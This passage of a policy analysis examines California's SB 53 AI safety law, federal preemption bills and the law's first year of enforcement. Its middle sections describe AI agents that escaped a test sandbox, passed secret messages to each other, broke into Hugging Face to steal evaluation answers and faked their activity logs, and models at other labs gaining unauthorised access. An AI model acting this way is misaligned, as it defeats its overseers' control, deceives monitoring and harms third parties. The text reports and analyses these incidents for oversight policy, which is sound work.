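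They mention free speech only in passing, but a free speech challenge may be the bigger threat to SB 53. The law works mainly by requiring companies to publish information, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has found that comparable disclosure laws for social media violated the First Amendment.

### Competition with China

Lehane wrote that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey US state laws and would benefit if their American rivals faced inconsistent ones. He asked Newsom to imagine the Space Race if state rules had held back California's aerospace industry. Roberts made much the same argument and pointed to progress at the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Manus.

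However, a federal law would also burden American companies and leave many Chinese ones alone. The argument therefore counts against state rules only if they cost companies more than a federal one would. It is also hard to reconcile with Lehane's recommendation of the EU Code in the same letter, since the Code is broader than any of the state laws.

SB 53 imposes a small burden by this measure. Developers don't have to wait for approval, or delay a release except to finish documents that most of them already write. The California Attorney General (2025), Rob Bonta, told congressional leaders that 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies were in California, even though the state had been the first to pass a comprehensive privacy law. This is some evidence that regulation doesn't drive the industry away, but it can't show the effect of SB 53, which was not yet in force.

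### OpenAI changes its position

A year after Lehane's letter, OpenAI called on California to make SB 53 stricter. In a LinkedIn post on 21 August 2026, its global affairs team called the law an "important foundation for frontier AI safety", according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI proposed two amendments. The first would require companies to monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as a model breaching another organisation's security and compromising its confidential information. The second would require stronger security throughout development, so that models could not get around internal controls.

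OpenAI had in mind an incident in July, when two of its models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find information that would help them cheat on an evaluation. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the company's new safeguards had come at "great cost and delays to frontier research". If California required them of everyone, OpenAI's rivals would bear similar costs. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this could create a "moat" around established firms, but he thought the safeguards might be necessary anyway.

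OpenAI explained its wider position on 9 September, when Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that states should "fill the vacuum and raise the bar" until Congress acted. If enough states adopted similar rules, Congress could turn them into national law, an approach he called "reverse federalism". He endorsed four more California bills and admitted that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them. He attributed the change to the recent jump in AI capabilities.

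Lehane also wrote that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53. This is true of 2026 but misleading about 2025. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that the company lobbied against the legislation that year, and at the very least its letter asked for a way around California's requirements. (Engadget dates the opposition to 2024, when the bill under debate was SB 1047.)

OpenAI still wants the federal government to take the lead, states to align their rules, and small developers to be exempt. It also thinks the federal government is best placed to require independent assessments, partly because assessors need access to highly sensitive information. But it gave up its reliance on voluntary agreements, which in 2025 it had offered to the federal government in exchange for relief from state bills, and to California as a way to satisfy state rules. By September 2026 it wanted Congress to make safety requirements mandatory,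 and it supported binding state laws in the meantime. That brought it close to the position Anthropic had taken a year earlier.

### The push for federal preemption

Most proposals in Washington would have gone much further than OpenAI's letter. Whether SB 53 survives depends mainly on whether Congress lets states set stricter rules than the federal ones.

| Measure | Floor or ceiling? | What would happen to SB 53? |
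|---|---|---|
| Ten-year ban, removed in July 2025 | Neither: a ban with no federal standard | California could probably not have enforced it |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Neither: lawsuits and funding pressure | It stands unless a court strikes it down |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Ceiling for three years | A federal version replaces it |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Ceiling with no end date | Federal rules replace most of it |
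| Senate draft, September 2026 | Apparently a ceiling | Federal law probably overrides it |
| FRONTIER Act revision, November 2026 | Floor | Its stricter provisions survive |

The ban was part of a large budget bill, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025. Wiener announced his rewrite of SB 53 about a week later.

President Trump then tried to act without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving some federal broadband money. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the task force would have to persuade a judge that SB 53 was unlawful, perhaps with an argument like Perault and Ramaswamy's.

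In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". It wanted to stop states from regulating AI development because it considered development "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. States would have kept general laws on matters such as fraud and child protection, but not SB 53, which regulates development.

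Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a more detailed plan on 4 June, a draft of the Great American AI Act. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) said the draft would have "federalized" SB 53. It would have required large developers to publish and follow safety plans, as California does, and also to undergo outside audits. State attorneys general could have helped enforce the federal rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a state law and preempting it.

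The draft would have been stricter than SB 53 in some important ways. It allowed penalties of up to $1 million a day, so a violation lasting 30 days could have cost a company $30 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. But Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), complained that the draft would stop states from responding to new harms. LawAI, a legal research group, called it the best federal attempt so far but thought it should not pass without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

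Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. In Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), their co-sponsor Scott Peters contrasted its uniform standards with "a fifty-state patchwork". The bill keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but sorts developers mainly by what they spend:

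- A large developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It needs an annual compliance audit.
- A very large developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. It also needs a licensed outside organisation to assess continually whether its safeguards are good enough.

Birch, the invented company with $400 million in revenue, is not subject to SB 53's heaviest duties, but it would count as large under the FRONTIER Act if it had spent $1 billion. The act would also let the Commerce Department temporarily stop a developer from releasing or even using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which California cannot do under SB 53.

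In return, states could not impose new duties on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53 among the laws this clause targeted. SB 53's whistleblower protections fall outside those categories, so they might have survived. That would have mattered, because ARI found that the federal bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson also objected that preemption would begin at once, while the market for outside assessors would take years to develop. In the meantime, the country could have had less oversight than California had already required.

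Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were meanwhile negotiating their own bill. According to a Reuters report summarised in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), it would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published a text by mid-September, so it was unclear how much of SB 53 they meant to displace.

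On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act with what she called "floor preemption", under which state laws that protect people more than the federal bill would survive. This is close to what Bonta had requested a year earlier, when he told Congress that any federal law should be "a floor, not a ceiling". The full text had not appeared by 29 November. Which parts of SB 53 California keeps could depend on whether the text has courts compare it with the federal law as a whole or one provision at a time. A floor would leave companies with much of the patchwork of state laws.

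The November midterm elections improved the prospects for a federal floor. Democrats will hold both chambers of Congress from January 2027, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that this could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws. Bills not passed by then will lapse, so the FRONTIER Act would have to be reintroduced. Trump, who has pressed Congress to override state AI rules, could still veto a bill that left them in place. Unless he and the new Congress agree on a bill, or a court intervenes, SB 53 will stay in force as it is.

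## What has the law done since January 2026?

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and models that sabotage their developer's work or escape its control. Anthropic kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document.

OpenAI also has two documents. Its Preparedness Framework, which predates the law, defines when a model counts as a "high" or "critical" risk. In May 2026 it added a Frontier Governance Framework to meet regulators' requirements. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the new document commits OpenAI to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI is supposed to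 give the model a tier from one to three in each category and apply the safeguards for that tier.

The law seems to have led OpenAI to publish an extra document but not much more information about its models. The company kept publishing evaluations under the old framework and gave no tiers under the new one. KQED also mentioned that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses nine leading AI companies, had warned that many of them were quietly retreating from safety commitments. SB 53 lets a company weaken its framework, but it must publish and justify any material change. The clearest change since January is that disclosure became compulsory, and there is less sign that it became more detailed.

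### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public test of the law came within six weeks. In early February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, meaning it might help someone cause significant harm by hacking.

The framework called for special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. If the allegation is true, OpenAI broke a promise that SB 53 had just made legally binding.

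OpenAI replied that it did not need the safeguards. Its argument went roughly like this:

1. The wording of the framework was ambiguous, and the Midas Project had misread it.
2. OpenAI had meant that a model needed the extra safeguards only if it combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods.
3. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that kind of autonomy in indirect tests, and OpenAI's internal experts agreed that it lacked it.
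4. OpenAI had therefore followed its framework.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the documents ambiguous. The third step is also open to doubt. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, and the Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

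OpenAI's timing is the weakest part of its defence. SB 53 would have allowed it to amend the framework openly before the release. Instead, OpenAI explained what the framework meant in the safety report that accompanied the model, when it needed that clarification. The clarification may still have been sincere.

A court would have had to decide what OpenAI meant by its own words, and then whether the model had an ability that OpenAI could not measure directly. This problem comes from the law's design. Analysts for the California State Assembly noted in 2025 that the bill set no particular standards and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they dealt with catastrophic risks.

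Suppose one AI company, Cedar, promises to withhold any model that scores above 50 on a named hacking test, while another, Rowan, promises "appropriate safeguards where warranted". If Cedar releases a model that scored 60, the attorney general can easily prove a violation. Rowan could release the same model and argue for years about what "appropriate" means. Cedar takes on more legal risk by making the more specific promise, so its lawyers have a reason to make the next version vaguer.

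Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets". Attorney General Rob Bonta's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny any investigation. Bonta has apparently announced no action over GPT-5.3-Codex since then.

### The missing risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 at least three times that year. Forlini reported that OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI should have published twelve risk tiers, one for each of four categories in each release, but it had published none.

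OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit regulatory requirements. It had rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. But according to the Midas Project, that framework has no assessment for loss of control, the danger that OpenAI's models had demonstrated in July.

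This complaint is stronger than February's because less of it depends on interpretation. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it apparently broke its own framework. If it assigned them but kept them private, the question is whether its system cards still summarised its risk assessments well enough to satisfy SB 53.

### Was the Hugging Face attack a critical safety incident?

California has not published an official count of the critical safety incidents that developers have reported to it, and its Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce its first annual summary until 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing on 10 August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reported.

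The best-documented incident of the year is the attack on Hugging Face in July. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how it began. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. It had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking and put the agents in a sandbox, a closed computing environment with no internet access. The agents found a previously unknown software flaw, got online and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

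Around 1,200 agents found a message board where they could leave each other secret messages, and about 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. For three of the four kinds of critical safety incident, he was plainly right:

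| Kind of incident | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to model weights, with death or injury | No: nobody died or was injured |
| A catastrophic risk that materialises and causes harm | No: the damage was limited |
| Loss of control, with death or injury | No: OpenAI lost control, but nobody was injured |
| Deception that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

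The last kind has three elements. The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena were unsure about this because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks much more like deception.

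The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to provoke it. The attack probably meets this requirement, since OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to hack and was not trying to make them deceive anyone.

The hardest element to judge is whether catastrophic risk materially increased. Arnold and Llerena thought the attack fell far short of the mass injury or billion-dollar damage in the law's definition. But the clause is about the risk a model poses, so the limited damage doesn't settle whether this element was met. The definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks carried out without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and OpenAI's agents had just done both. Snow's conclusion is defensible, but he gave it before METR and Redwood Research published their findings.

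A report to the state might not have revealed much anyway. Arnold and Llerena note that the law requires little more than the date and a brief summary, and OpenAI voluntarily published its own summary. Their main criticism is that the law requires a report only if an incident shows deception or higher risk, which a developer often can't determine without investigating first. Reports are supposed to help establish exactly that. They would have companies report anything unexpected that reveals dangerous capabilities or a security failure.

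European law was broader in this case. According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026), the attack was reportable under the EU's AI Act, although similar future incidents may not be.

### The attorney general's lawsuit

In response to the Hugging Face attack, California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company in San Francisco on 16 November, according to Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026).

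In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew to be dangerous without proper safeguards or oversight. He alleges that the company missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. He also alleges that it misled the public about its precautions and failed to follow its own internal policies.

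Those last two accusations resemble what SB 53 prohibits, but the first page of the complaint instead cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. The state's biggest AI safety case so far therefore does not appear to rest mainly on SB 53. Bonta may have preferred the other laws because he wants a court to order OpenAI to stop its risky testing, whereas SB 53's main sanction is a fine.

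The complaint also shows how much SB 53's reporting rules can miss. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had to report these incidents only if they hurt someone or fell into another reportable category.

Bonta says that even with subpoenas he received mainly public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told reporters that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. He objected that the suit singled out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab had identified. Anthropic and Meta have indeed disclosed incidents in which their models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The court has not yet decided whether Bonta's allegations are true.

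### How much can outsiders learn?

METR and Redwood Research could investigate the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI gave them access, and OpenAI set the terms. They looked at 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregularities in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded, Mission Local reported.

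Calvin told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but had said little about OpenAI's organisational failures, and that it was still unclear what the company knew and when. SB 53 would not have settled this, because it does not require developers to give outside auditors access. A company that refused to let METR investigate would have broken the law only if its own framework had promised an outside investigation.

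### Too weak, or a first step?

Critics had predicted some of these problems. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that the law had no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quoted Newsom as saying the bill "does a little, not enough". The events of 2026 mostly support ARI's objection. A watchdog that reads safety documents made the allegations against OpenAI, and the victim of the July attack was the first to discover it.

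The whistleblower protections could in theory make up for the lack of routine checks. But Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments that narrowed who qualifies. For example, an engineer who builds training software and sees an agent escape may not be protected, because managing the risk of critical safety incidents is not part of the job. A contractor who saw the same escape would not be covered at all.

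The fullest defence of the law is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer. Singer and his co-authors argue that lawmakers who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, but that waiting leaves society exposed. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. They call it "a critical first step" and accept that California still needs better outside assessment, fuller information about serious incidents, and a response to AI that automates AI research.

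Their independence is open to some question. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped write the report, was one of the three experts who led Newsom's working group and has since joined Anthropic. Another writer now works for California's Office of Emergency Services. But Singer and his colleagues disclose these moves and are frank about what the law lacks.

John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, similarly argues in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandated transparency is "the right starting point" because AI changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up.

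This is a good reason not to write a particular safety test into law, but a weaker reason to let a company keep a loss of control secret until someone is hurt, or to skip outside checks. A legislature can require disclosure and outside checks without deciding how a model should be built.

The law's first year also gave mixed support to the evidence argument. Lawmakers learned a great deal about frontier AI in 2026, but much of it came from companies' voluntary disclosures, Hugging Face, invited researchers and Bonta's subpoenas. SB 53's main public contribution was to turn OpenAI's safety policies into commitments that the company could be sued for breaking. State officials may have learned more from the law's confidential summaries, but the public can't judge that.

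### New York and Illinois

Like SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require published safety frameworks and incident reports. Arnold and Llerena point out that all three laws define a critical safety incident in identical words. The gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed in California's law therefore also exists in the other two.

The laws differ mainly in how strict they are. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) describes both newer laws as having stronger requirements than California's. New York gives oversight to a new office in its financial regulator and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It also has a shorter deadline for incident reports, though this helps only if the law requires the incident to be reported.

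The three states each let developers meet certain state duties by complying with a substantially equivalent federal standard, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026).

The states may find it harder to share what they learn with each other. Arnold and Llerena criticised some state laws for limiting the sharing of companies' assessments of internal use, which may contain the most important warnings. Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states could exchange confidential reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already have.

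### California's next steps

California passed two laws in 2026 that begin to restore the outside checks that were removed from SB 53 before it passed. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a framework for independent organisations that can assess the safety of AI systems. AB 1405, by Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Newsom has ordered state agencies to implement both quickly, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

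These laws help to create a supply of qualified assessors, but a general duty on frontier developers to use them is still only a proposal. It is among the recommendations that California's Government Operations Agency published on 18 November, after consulting four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. The agency proposed that:

- the state set baseline safety standards, which companies now set for themselves
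- independent bodies test models throughout training, development and deployment
- companies report more kinds of safety incident
- companies have verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency
- the state be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

These recommendations are not law. They would change the basic approach of SB 53, which lets companies choose their own safeguards and has the state enforce those commitments. They would also bring back, in some form, the outside audits and shutdown requirements of SB 1047. Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the Legislature and the next governor will largely decide what to do with his agency's recommendations.
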